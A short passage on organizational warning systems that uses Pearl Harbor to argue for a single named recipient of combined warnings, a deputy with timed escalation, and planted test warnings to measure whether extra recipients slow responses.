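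When warning channels have separate owners, somebody has to combine their warnings. At Pearl Harbor, nobody combined the Navy's submarine report with the Army's radar report. Each pair of channels therefore needs a named person who receives the output of both, has the authority to act, and must record a decision on every warning.

Like the reader of a speak-up channel, this person needs a deputy in case she is away. If every warning goes to both at once, each may assume the other is dealing with it. It is safer to send each warning to her first, and to the deputy only if she hasn't acknowledged it within, say, 15 minutes.

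The organization can test whether extra recipients help by planting warnings at irregular times and varying how many people receive them. Bunn suggested a similar test for nuclear sites, using mock attacks to show how the number of guards affects their performance. If five recipients respond more slowly than one, the organization should send the warnings to only one person.
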